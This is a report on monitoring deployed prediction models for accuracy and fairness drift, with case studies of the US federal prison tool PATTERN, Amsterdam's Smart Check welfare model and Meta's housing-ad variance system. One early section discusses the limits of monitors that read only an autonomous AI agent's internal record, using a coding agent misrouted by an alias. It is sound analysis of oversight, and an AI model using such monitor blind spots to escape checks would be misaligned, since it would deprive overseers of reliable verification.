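Neither FairCanary nor Ferrara's test works without data on group membership, and overall figures are little help in finding gaps between groups. If group B supplies 20% of cases and overall accuracy is 90%, accuracy in group B could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The operator can ask a sample of people which group they belong to, or estimate group membership, as Meta has estimated race from names and addresses, but estimates add errors.

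| | Group recorded | Group not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes recorded | Accuracy, error rates and calibration, overall and by group | The same measures, overall only |
| Outcomes missing | Selection rates and predictions by group; estimated error rates by group if scores are calibrated within each group | Drift in inputs and predictions; estimated overall accuracy if scores are calibrated |

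### What a system's own record can settle

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general argument about whether a monitor can certify, from an autonomous AI system's internal record alone, that the system still pursues the goal its owners set. The record contains every input, output and log that the system can read.

A monitor that reads only the record cannot reliably detect drift when two situations can leave the same record although the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them. The monitor must reach the same verdict in both, so it is wrong in one. In the paper's example, a coding agent has to update one service and reaches it through an alias. If a hidden setting points the alias to a different service and every response looks the same, the record will not show the mistake, but authenticated information about the service's identity would.

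The proof is valid, but its premise nearly assumes its conclusion. If the same record can arise in two situations that call for different verdicts, the record cannot settle which verdict is correct. Li and colleagues accept that designers must still establish, for each deployment, whether such a pair of situations exists.

Without outcomes, a model's records may not show whether it meets its accuracy goal. If the model gives 100 cases a score of 0.9, the records are the same whether 90% or 70% of those predictions are right, but only the first result would meet a declared goal of 85%. A bank that keeps accurate group records can check the four-fifths rule by calculating selection rates from them. If it deletes the group column, it can no longer do this, since the same decisions may satisfy or break the rule depending on who the applicants were.

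Adding monitors that use the same data does not help. FMMO's four signals all come from the inputs and the model, so concept drift that left the inputs unchanged would affect none of them.

The argument rules out only certification that is never wrong. Li and colleagues accept that sampled outcomes and assumptions about the data can still support useful statistical guarantees. The proof also does not show that a human has to do the checking, since an automatic feed of loan repayments could distinguish the two situations. Li and colleagues base their claim that human judgment is indispensable on a separate premise, that people or institutions must set and revise the goals of systems that serve human purposes.

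### What a small audit adds

A few outcomes can be enough to detect a large fall in accuracy. If an auditor checks 50 randomly chosen predictions from a model with an estimated accuracy of 90%, about 45 should be right. If accuracy has actually dropped to 70%, about 35 will be right. A model that was still 90% accurate would score that low in fewer than one in a thousand such audits.

*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) combines a small sample that has outcomes with a large one that does not, to estimate true and false positive rates and the AUC. For accuracy, the simplest version of this approach is

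estimate = average confidence in all cases + (accuracy in the sample − average confidence in the sample)

If every prediction has a confidence score of 0.9 and 35 of 50 sampled predictions are right, the estimated accuracy is 90% + (70% − 90%) = 70%. The scores no longer have to be calibrated, because the sample corrects them. Scores that distinguish well between right and wrong predictions also make the estimate more precise, but identical scores like these do not.

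The auditor needs more outcomes if accuracy has fallen unevenly. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which random errors affect all cases equally, so she needs to estimate only one rate. In another example, accuracy falls from 100% to 20% as one input increases, and she needs outcomes from across the whole range. Measuring fairness gaps also takes more outcomes, because a random sample of 50 would contain only about ten people from a group that makes up 20% of cases. She should therefore sample each group separately, which again requires group records.

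An audit works best when the outcome already exists but takes work to establish, as when a second radiologist has to read an X-ray. It cannot shorten the wait for an outcome that takes three years, or recover outcomes that the model's own decisions prevent. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid unless it lends to a random sample of them.

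## The US federal prison risk tool and its yearly review

The US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses a tool called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) to estimate the risk of recidivism in the three years after release, so the Bureau has to wait three years to find out whether its predictions were right. General recidivism is a return to federal custody or any new arrest, excluding traffic offences other than drink-driving. Violent recidivism is a new arrest for a violent act. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Department of Justice to review the tool every year. The published reviews report accuracy and racial fairness separately. Over the years they cover, accuracy hardly changed while one fairness gap kept growing.

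### What a score decides

PATTERN consists of four point scales, which cover general and violent recidivism for men and for women. Each adds up points for age, criminal history, misconduct in prison, completed courses and similar items. The scoring guide appears in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), by the Department of Justice's research agency. Take a 35-year-old man with eight criminal history points, a high school diploma, an untreated drug problem and no record of violence or misconduct. His general score is

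21 (age 30 to 40) + 24 (seven to nine criminal history points) − 2 (diploma) = 43

Low risk ends at 39, so he counts as medium risk. If he completes two of the courses on the list, he loses six points and drops to low risk. Turning 41 would lower his score by seven points. His violent score is 19, which is low risk, but the Bureau uses the higher of the two levels.

A prisoner's risk level affects how soon he leaves prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, and those at minimum or low risk earn 15 if their risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments. The extra credit adds up to about two months per year served. Credits allow an earlier move to supervised release, home confinement or a halfway house. Prisoners at medium or high risk must petition the warden before their credits count, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by the Government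 Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

### What the law asks for

According to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), the Attorney General must by law review and validate the risk assessment system every year and publish the result. The review must check that the assessments are based on things a prisoner can change, and compare recidivism rates among "similarly classified prisoners" from different demographic groups. The institute hired two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, for this work. Their reviews separately assess predictive accuracy, dynamic validity (whether scores can change in custody, and whether the changes mean anything) and racial and ethnic neutrality.

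Comparing recidivism among similarly classified prisoners amounts to checking calibration by group, so Congress more or less chose a fairness measure. But it set no numerical limit on disparities, requiring only that the department reduce them "to the greatest extent possible".

### Scoring errors and version 1.3

The first review, in January 2021, did not get as far as validating the tool. The consultants found wrong points for three items on the published scoring sheets and a wrong boundary between minimum and low risk for men. On the violent scale for women, for example, criminal history counted double. The developers had also made mistakes in the data they used to derive the points, such as counting each day of work in prison industries as a separate completed work programme.

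Correcting the data changed 37 of the 60 weights. Among the 130,669 people in custody on one day in November 2020, about 4% would have crossed the cutoff between low and medium risk. The Bureau corrected the scoring sheets and reassessed 1,745 people, but postponed changing the weights. The developers had calculated the published AUCs for this version, 0.77 to 0.79, with the intended points, so the AUCs did not reflect the errors in the scoring sheets.

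The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (December 2021) presented version 1.3, which had new weights and AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79. It also reported that for more than 20% of prisoners, the risk level staff had calculated by hand differed from the one software calculated from the Bureau's records. The Bureau had automated the scoring in August 2021.

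This was the first review to test neutrality across five racial and ethnic groups. The consultants found that the general scales overpredicted recidivism for several groups relative to white people, as they had in the earlier version. The department adopted version 1.3 in April 2022 and changed some of the cutpoints, the scores that separate the risk levels. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) then found AUCs of 0.76 to 0.78 for people released in fiscal 2018, and found that the overprediction persisted.

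### The review of August 2024

The fourth review covers 40,293 people released in fiscal 2019 (October 2018 to September 2019), of whom 5,157 were women. AUCs calculated from each person's last assessment before release ranged from 0.745 to 0.776 across the four scales and follow-up periods of one, two and three years. The risk levels also separated people well by recidivism rate. Among men, 9.6% of those at minimum risk on the general scale recidivated within three years, compared with 31.4% at low, 58.9% at medium and 77.5% at high risk.

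To test dynamic validity, the consultants looked at the 29,954 men with at least two assessments. Their general scores fell by 7.5 points on average, including 2.4 points from getting older. About 30% moved to a lower risk level and 3% to a higher one. Of the men who moved down, 35.5% recidivated, compared with 64.8% of those who moved up. Scores at the last assessment also predicted recidivism better than scores at the first, so the changes in score help predict recidivism. These results do not show that prison courses prevent crime, because the men who complete courses may be those who would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

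### Testing for differential prediction

Differential prediction means that people from different groups with the same score recidivate at different rates. To test for it, the consultants fit a logistic regression:

log-odds of recidivism = a + b × score + d(group)

White people are the reference group, so their d is zero. If a given score corresponds to the same recidivism rate in every group, d is zero for the other groups too. A negative d means that a group's members recidivate less often than white people with the same score, so the tool overpredicts their risk relative to white people. A positive d means underprediction. A further model adds terms that let the difference vary with the score, but few of them were statistically significant.

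For Black men on the general scale, e^d was 0.71. At a score where half of white men recidivate, the white men's odds are 1 and the Black men's are 0.71, so the rate for Black men is 0.71 / 1.71 = 42%. The difference is smaller at very low and very high scores. The National Institute of Justice reports these averages, in percentage points:

| Recidivism compared with white people with the same score | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
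|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, men | −6.6 | −4.3 | −9.3 | +12.5 |
| General, women | −7.9 | −4.4 | −9.9* | +11.1 |
| Violent, men | +4.9 | +1.3 | −2.1* | +1.4* |
| Violent, women | +1.6 | +0.9* | −3.3* | +2.2* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Statistical significance does not reliably show which of these gaps matter. The 1.3-point difference for Hispanic men is significant because the group was large (7,514 men), while the 9.9-point difference for Asian women is not, because the group was small (96 women).

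The averages also understate the problem at the cutpoint between low and medium risk, where a few points on the scale decide who gets the extra credits. Among women released in 2014 and 2015, the average overprediction for Black women was about six percentage points, but at the cutpoint it was about ten, with recidivism rates of 44% for Black women and 54% for white women.

By contrast, the tool underpredicts recidivism for Native Americans. Of the Native American men whom the general scale placed at minimum or low risk, 53% recidivated, compared with 26% of white men. One reason, suggested by the National Institute of Justice in 2021, is that the records may understate these men's criminal histories, because until recently tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest information to the national system.

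### How equal AUCs can hide overprediction

On the general scale, the AUC was 0.775 for white women and 0.783 for Black women. Someone who compared only these figures would conclude that the scale works equally well for both, yet it overpredicts by 7.9 points for Black women. An invented tool with only two scores shows how this can happen:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 60 of 100 recidivate | 30 of 70 recidivate |
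| Low score | 20 of 100 recidivate | 10 of 90 recidivate |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.71 |

At each score, group 2 has half as many recidivists as group 1 and the same number of non-recidivists. In both groups, three quarters of the recidivists and a third of the non-recidivists have the high score. The AUC is the same for both groups because it depends only on how the scores of recidivists compare with those of non-recidivists. But a high score means a 60% risk in group 1 and a 43% risk in group 2. The error rates are also equal, so this tool would satisfy equalized odds and still fail the comparison that the First Step Act requires.

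PATTERN's general scale for men does badly on both measures. Among men who did not recidivate, it had rated 41% of Black men as medium or high risk, compared with 19% of white men. Among men rated medium or high risk, 66% of Black men recidivated, compared with 72% of white men.

### A gap that grew while the AUC held steady

A comparison of the 2021 and 2024 reviews shows fairness drift in the general scale for men. The recidivism rates come from adding up the counts in the reviews' appendices.

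| Fiscal year of release | AUC, white and Black men | Recidivism, white and Black men | Black men compared with white men with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 and 2015 | 0.797, 0.756 | 40%, 55% | −0.5 points (not significant) |
| 2016 | 0.802, 0.768 | 41%, 53% | −2.1 points |
| 2017 | 0.808, 0.766 | 43%, 54% | −3.0 points |
| 2019 | 0.799, 0.753 | 43%, 50% | −6.6 points |

The gap in recidivism rates between Black and white men shrank from 15 percentage points to 7. The tool's weights did not change, because they are based on people released between 2009 and 2013, so the same score gradually came to mean something different in the two groups. This is concept drift, at least as measured by recorded arrests. The AUCs stayed within about 0.015 of their starting values, so a monitor that tracked only AUC would have missed the drift.

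The National Institute of Justice acknowledges that changing arrest rates may have influenced these results. Those changes cannot fully explain the results, because the overprediction for Black women was already present in the data used to develop the tool.

### Rearrest as the outcome

An arrest depends on what the police do as well as on what the person does. A common concern is that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods makes Black people look riskier than they are. If so, the tool's overprediction of Black men's risk is harder to dismiss, because arrest data understate it. For example, if 50% of white men and 43% of Black men with the same score are arrested again, the overprediction appears to be seven percentage points. But if five of every 100 Black men were arrested for behaviour for which the police would have left a white man alone, the comparable rate for Black men is 38% and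 the overprediction is 12 points.

By the same reasoning, the violent scale may only appear to underpredict for Black men. Their extra 4.9 points could reflect more violence or more arrests for the same conduct, and arrest records don't show which. Criminal history, which counts for up to 40 points on the general scales, may bring similar bias into the scores.

Policing also changes over time. The institute warned in August 2024 that COVID-19 and the unrest of summer 2020 might distort the results for the next cohort. But the three-year follow-up of people released in fiscal 2019 included all of 2020, so the warning also applies to the latest published figures.

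### Predictions that nobody had acted on

The Bureau started using PATTERN in January 2020, after everyone in the 2019 cohort had left prison. The consultants reconstructed the scores from old records, so the review, like the study of the veterans' hospitals, does not measure the effects of using the tool. A low score can now lead to earlier release, which might raise or lower the chance of a new arrest.

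The AUCs also leave out mistakes in everyday use, because they describe reconstructed scores that software calculated from a database. They could not have shown that staff were giving a fifth of prisoners a different risk level. Automation has fixed much of that problem, but not the problem of late assessments. GAO found that about three quarters of the 57,902 people who entered a facility between June 2022 and March 2024 had their first risk assessment within the required 28 days.

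The review came out almost two years after the last people in the 2019 cohort completed their three years in September 2022. Some of this delay is avoidable, because the consultants also ran the differential prediction test on one-year and two-year outcomes and the findings were much the same. One-year results for this cohort could have been available from late 2020, early enough to inform the design of version 1.3.

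### Moved cutpoints and a different outcome

The department has so far responded mainly by moving the cutpoints. In April 2022 the Attorney General raised the boundary between low and medium risk on both general scales, raising the highest low-risk score for women from 34 to 38. More people became eligible for the extra credits, including a larger proportion of minority prisoners. But a Black woman who scores 36 is still less likely to recidivate than a white woman with the same score, though both now count as low risk. The National Institute of Justice accepts that the change does not directly correct differential prediction.

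The new cutpoints probably reduced the number of people the tool wrongly holds back. Between the 2017 cohort, assessed with the old cutpoints, and the 2019 cohort, assessed with the new ones, the general scale's false positive rate fell from 50% to 41% for Black men and from 24% to 19% for white men. But the share of recidivists it placed at minimum or low risk rose by nine percentage points in both groups. Some of these changes may come from differences between the cohorts.

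Correcting the scores themselves is harder. For women released in 2014 and 2015, the consultants calculated that subtracting 6.1 points from Black women's general scores would align their predictions with white women's. That is about the same reduction a woman gets for completing four courses. But adjusting scores by race raises constitutional questions about equal protection. The consultants also tried reducing the weight of the items that contributed most to the differences. This narrowed some gaps, but it does not work for five groups at once, because the tool overpredicts for some and underpredicts for others.

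The other planned response is to predict reconviction instead of rearrest, which outside experts and advocates had urged in 2022. In September 2023 the Bureau announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect the data, but a year later the institute could not say when the data would be ready. Using convictions would exclude arrests that don't lead to a conviction. It would also make the outcome depend on prosecutors and courts, and the wait for results could get even longer because a conviction comes later than an arrest.

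### No new review since August 2024

The latest PATTERN review listed on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' web page of published reviews, *AG Reports on FSA*, is from August 2024. A September 2024 entry concerns SPARC-13, a separate tool that assesses prisoners' needs. No later PATTERN review appears to have come out by December 2026, 28 months after the last one. The earlier gaps between reviews were 11, 15 and 17 months.

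The duty to review the risk tool does not seem to have ended, since the provision requires review "on an annual basis" and gives no end date. A separate requirement to report to Congress on the First Step Act as a whole expired in 2025, because the U.S. Code's *Title 18, §3634* limited it to five years. GAO recommended extending that requirement and noted in March 2026 that Congress had not acted. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new First Step Act Office that will oversee time credits and monitor compliance with the law, but the announcement does not mention a PATTERN review.

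Outside researchers can only partly fill the gap. Bhati (2024), in *First Step Act*, estimated recidivism among people released under the Act, but had to rely on aggregate figures and assumptions because individual data were unavailable. Testing for differential prediction requires each person's score, group and outcome. The next review was due to cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020, the first cohort to include prisoners the Bureau had scored with PATTERN before release. Their three-year outcomes have been complete since September 2023.

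## Amsterdam's welfare fraud pilot

Amsterdam could check its Smart Check model much sooner than the Bureau of Prisons can check PATTERN, because staff investigated every application the model flagged. Smart Check selected welfare applications for investigation. In early tests, it wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The city corrected this and piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, but the model then wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it.

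Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, explains why the city was so careful. The Dutch government had used risk profiles to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

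### The model and its declared goals

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input so staff can see what raised a score. The 15 inputs included assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated, and a third made the final decision.

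According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted the algorithm to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to outperform caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, its public entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city lists similar aims and promises to monitor quality and fairness closely, but sets no maximum gap between groups.

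The city did choose a fairness measure, the false positive share:

false positive share = wrongly flagged applicants in a group / all applicants in that group

It reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that every group should bear equally. The measure is also practical, because it requires outcomes only for flagged applicants. To calculate the false positive rate, the city would also need to know which unflagged applications contained errors.

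For the original model, the choice of measure determined which group appeared worse off.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did nothing wrong (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

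The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but against Dutch applicants on the last, since flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes. The figures also imply different base rates, with about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants counted as worth investigating.

### Testing and reweighting

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. In May 2022 they ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

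The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to send women and Dutch nationals to a needless investigation.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, which changes how much each past case counts. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

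weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the outcome) / share of cases with both

Suppose the training data contain 500 Western and 500 non-Western applicants, and that 200 of the former and 300 of the latter were worth investigating. Half of all cases have the outcome, so each non-Western case worth investigating gets a weight of

(0.5 × 0.5) / 0.3 = 0.83

and each Western one gets 0.25 / 0.2 = 1.25. The weights for applicants who did nothing wrong are the reverse. Both groups then have a weighted base rate of 50%, and the model has less reason to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as suspicious. Amsterdam's weights moved in these directions.

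This removed most of the gap by nationality on the earlier applications. In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between men and women remained. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not measured, also grew substantially.

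When base rates differ between groups, a model cannot be perfectly equal on all these measures, but correcting a very unequal model can sometimes improve several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

However, reweighting tends to move errors between groups. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets for each of several combinations of group size and base rate. When the group with more cases was a minority, reweighting raised its share of missed cases by six percentage points, which accounted for about three quarters of the improvement in parity. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The harm in medicine is a missed case, but in Amsterdam it was a needless investigation, so the same mechanism would shift some of these investigations from non-Dutch applicants to Dutch ones.

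### The pilot on live applications

The pilot ran for about three months in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports and from April to July according to the register. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

| Model and applications | Whom it wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Original model, 2021–22 applications | Non-Dutch applicants (by about 30%), non-Western nationalities (almost twice as often), men (by 14%) |
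| Reweighted model, 2021–22 applications | Men; little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals, women (by 22%) |

The model also missed its effectiveness goals. The city investigated more applicants than before, and investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem than when caseworkers chose the cases. This comparison is with an earlier period because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not tell how caseworkers would have treated the same applicants.

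The increase in investigations has a plausible explanation. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process. If 7% is also the true rate among applicants, half of the training cases were positive, and nothing else differs, the real odds for an application that scores 0.56 are

(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096

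or a probability of about 9%. The threshold was then far too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of wrongly flagged people, but not necessarily by the same proportion in each group.

### Why did the bias change direction?

The contrast between the first test and the pilot is partly misleading, because both the model and the applications changed in between. The reweighted model went from little difference by nationality to a bias against Dutch applicants, and from a bias against men to a bias against women.

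The bias by sex changed even though nobody had corrected for sex. Reweighting by nationality could have shifted the balance between men and women indirectly, but on the 2021–22 applications the reweighted model was still biased against men. The correction alone therefore cannot explain why women fared worse in the pilot. For nationality, the correction may have suited the earlier applicants but gone too far for the later ones, much as data drift undid fairness corrections in the experiments by Deho and colleagues.

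A lower base rate does not explain the nationality result by itself. Suppose that after reweighting, the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, and the base rates were still 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Its false positive rates would be about 28% and 38%. If the base rate in both groups fell to 7% and the false positive rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag about 26% of all Dutch applicants and 35% of all non-Dutch ones. The old bias would return, which is the opposite of what happened. Something else about the applicants may have changed, such as their incomes or housing. Comparing the 15 inputs between the two periods would show whether it had.

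Chance could also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be about 17%. A fair model would produce a gap that large in about one pilot in eleven. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same relative gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Unless wrong flags were very common, then, the city's finding of a 22% gap between the sexes is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds.

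The training labels may have been biased, which would be more troubling. The city admitted that deciding what was "investigation-worthy" involved subjective judgement, and if past investigators were harder on some groups, the model would have learned this. But biased labels alone cannot explain why the reweighted model's results changed, because the same training data lay behind its results on the earlier applications.

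New labels could make the model appear biased against Dutch applicants. In the first test, experts reviewed flagged applications in an exercise without consequences, while in the pilot, staff were handling live cases. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants from groups of equal size, and 40 of those flagged in each group did nothing wrong. If investigators wrongly find fault with five of the 40 non-Dutch applicants, the records will list 40 wrong flags for Dutch applicants and 35 for non-Dutch applicants. The model will then appear 14% more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people, although it treated the groups equally.

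If investigators were more lenient towards women and Dutch nationals, that would also make the caseworkers appear biased against those two groups, and the caseworkers did appear so. This match is suggestive, but it would occur by chance one time in four, because the apparent bias could have gone in either direction for both gender and nationality.

The evidence cannot show whether the difference came from changes in the applicants, changes in investigators' judgements, or chance. A second investigator could test the labels by judging a sample of cases without knowing the applicants' nationality or sex. Running the original model on the pilot applications would help to isolate the effect of the correction, and the city gave Lighthouse Reports results for both versions of the model on all three sets of records. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records,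 so its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals. They could not fully reproduce some of the city's earlier results, including the split between training and test data, which adds to the uncertainty.

### Stopping the pilot

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to defend an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing and refinement, but accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

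The city had not said in advance how large a gap between groups would end the pilot, so it had to use judgement in calling the fairness result a departure. Effectiveness was simpler to judge because the city had carried out more investigations after promising fewer. It could have stopped for that reason even if the gaps had been due to chance, though a higher threshold might have fixed the problem.

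### Objections to the purpose

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had called for an end to the project in March 2022, two months before the first bias test. In its letter, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

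This objection would have remained even if the model had scored better on fairness. Imagine a model that catches 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of the others, at identical rates in every group. If 30 of 1,000 applications were fraudulent, it would flag 24 of them and 97 honest ones. Smart Check also looked for mistakes, which are more common than fraud, so a smaller share of its flags would be wrong. But someone would still have to decide how many needless investigations are acceptable, even if the error rates were equal across groups.

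In response to the council's feedback, the developers used fewer variables and excluded age. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, describes the council's contribution as "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm but omits the council's call to stop. De Koning doubted the council would ever have supported the project, because its members feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the members had distrusted the project from the start. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved it.

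Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide discrimination against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postal codes. More data might at least reveal such gaps. He also argued that the city should not use people's past behaviour to judge what they will do. He suggested an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

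Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, likewise argues that numbers cannot determine whether a distinction between people is justified. Amnesty International goes further and wants a ban on government risk profiling, with agencies to stop using such systems now (van Trigt, 2026, in *Amnesty International*). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that audits government systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

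### Did the pilot succeed by failing?

De Koning defends the project by saying that the city wanted to find out whether the model worked and was not committed to using it whatever happened. The pilot fits that description, since it revealed problems that the earlier tests had missed and the city stopped before the model became routine. By then, the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

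This is a reasonable argument for monitoring, but it only partly justifies the experiment. Applicants faced extra investigations as part of a test they had not agreed to join. City council members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. The public record is also incomplete. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate and more equal in its treatment of most groups.

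Stopping the model also meant returning to caseworkers, whose own errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, Groot Wassink proposed checking some applications at random, in addition to those that staff check because something looks suspicious. Random checks would provide outcomes for people whom nobody had suspected, so the city could estimate how often each group's applications contain problems and compare that with how often staff single the group out. The investigators' own judgements could still be biased.

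## Meta's housing advertisements under a court settlement

The US government's settlement with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, specifies to a tenth of a percentage point how large a gap between groups is acceptable, which Amsterdam never did. The settlement resolved a claim that Meta's software discriminated when it chose who would see housing advertisements. It set targets on which Meta had to report every four months, and an outside firm checked the figures. Meta met every target in all five published reviews, which run to August 2024. University researchers ran their own ads to test the system Meta used to meet the targets. They found that it made audiences more balanced, but that each ad reached fewer people.

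### From a discrimination claim to eight targets

The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in housing, including housing advertisements, on grounds such as race and sex. In June 2022 the government sued Meta under this law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, it was the government's first case against algorithmic bias under the act, and it challenged three practices:

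- Meta let advertisers include or exclude people by protected characteristics.
- It offered a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, partly on the basis of those characteristics.
- Its delivery algorithms, which also relied partly on them, decided which members of the target audience saw an ad.

The parties settled at once. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, according to the Justice Department's web page on the case. It also stopped using the lookalike tool for housing ads and agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected characteristics.

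A ban could not solve the third problem, because an algorithm can skew an audience even if the advertiser targets everyone. The settlement therefore required Meta to build a system to reduce the skew. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that the parties had agreed on targets for the system and the court would oversee compliance until 27 June 2026. The targets apply to ads for homes and, under the terms the Justice Department (2022) filed, to ads for mortgages, homeowner's insurance and appraisals.

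### Variance and coverage

An ad's eligible audience consists of the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. Its actual audience consists of those who saw this particular ad. The settlement compares the two by impressions, where one impression is one showing of an ad to one user:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |group's share of the eligible audience's impressions − group's share of this ad's impressions|

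The first share counts impressions of all ads over the 30 days, which allows for some groups using Meta more than others. Suppose women account for half of the eligible audience's impressions but only 42% of the ad's. The variance is

½ × (|50% − 42%| + |50% − 58%|) = 8%

which is inside the settlement's 10% limit but outside its 5% limit.

Variance here means the earth mover's distance, the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to make the two distributions match. It differs from the usual statistical variance. In the example, 8% of impressions would have to move from men to women.

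Coverage is the share of housing ads whose variance is within a limit. The settlement sets eight coverage targets, one for each combination of characteristic (sex or estimated race), variance limit (5% or 10%) and number of impressions (at least 300 or more than 1,000).

The targets are below 100% partly because chance alone produces some variance. If an ad has 300 impressions and each is equally likely to go to a man or a woman, the variance will exceed 5% about 8% of the time. With 1,000 impressions this almost never happens. Race has four categories (white, African American, Hispanic and other), so chance produces more variance for race than for sex.

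Meta could produce new figures every four months because this calculation, unlike the review of the federal prison tool, does not need outcome labels. The calculation still requires data on which group each user belongs to.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

The Variance Reduction System (VRS) adjusts an ad's delivery while the ad is running. When Meta has a space to fill on a user's screen, the ads that target this user compete in an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

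total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The action rate is the estimated probability that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Even if the advertiser targets everyone, the ad will tend to go to the people Meta expects to click.

VRS multiplies the bid by a factor that raises or lowers the ad's chance of winning. Suppose an ad has a bid of $2, an action rate of 3% and a quality score of 0.01, so its total value is 0.07. It loses to a rival ad with a total value of 0.08. If VRS raises the bid by a quarter, the total value becomes 0.085 and the ad wins.

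A machine-learning model chooses whether to raise or lower the bid. It receives the latest measurement of the ad's variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex. The advertiser does not see the adjustment or its effect on the price.

### Estimated race and added noise

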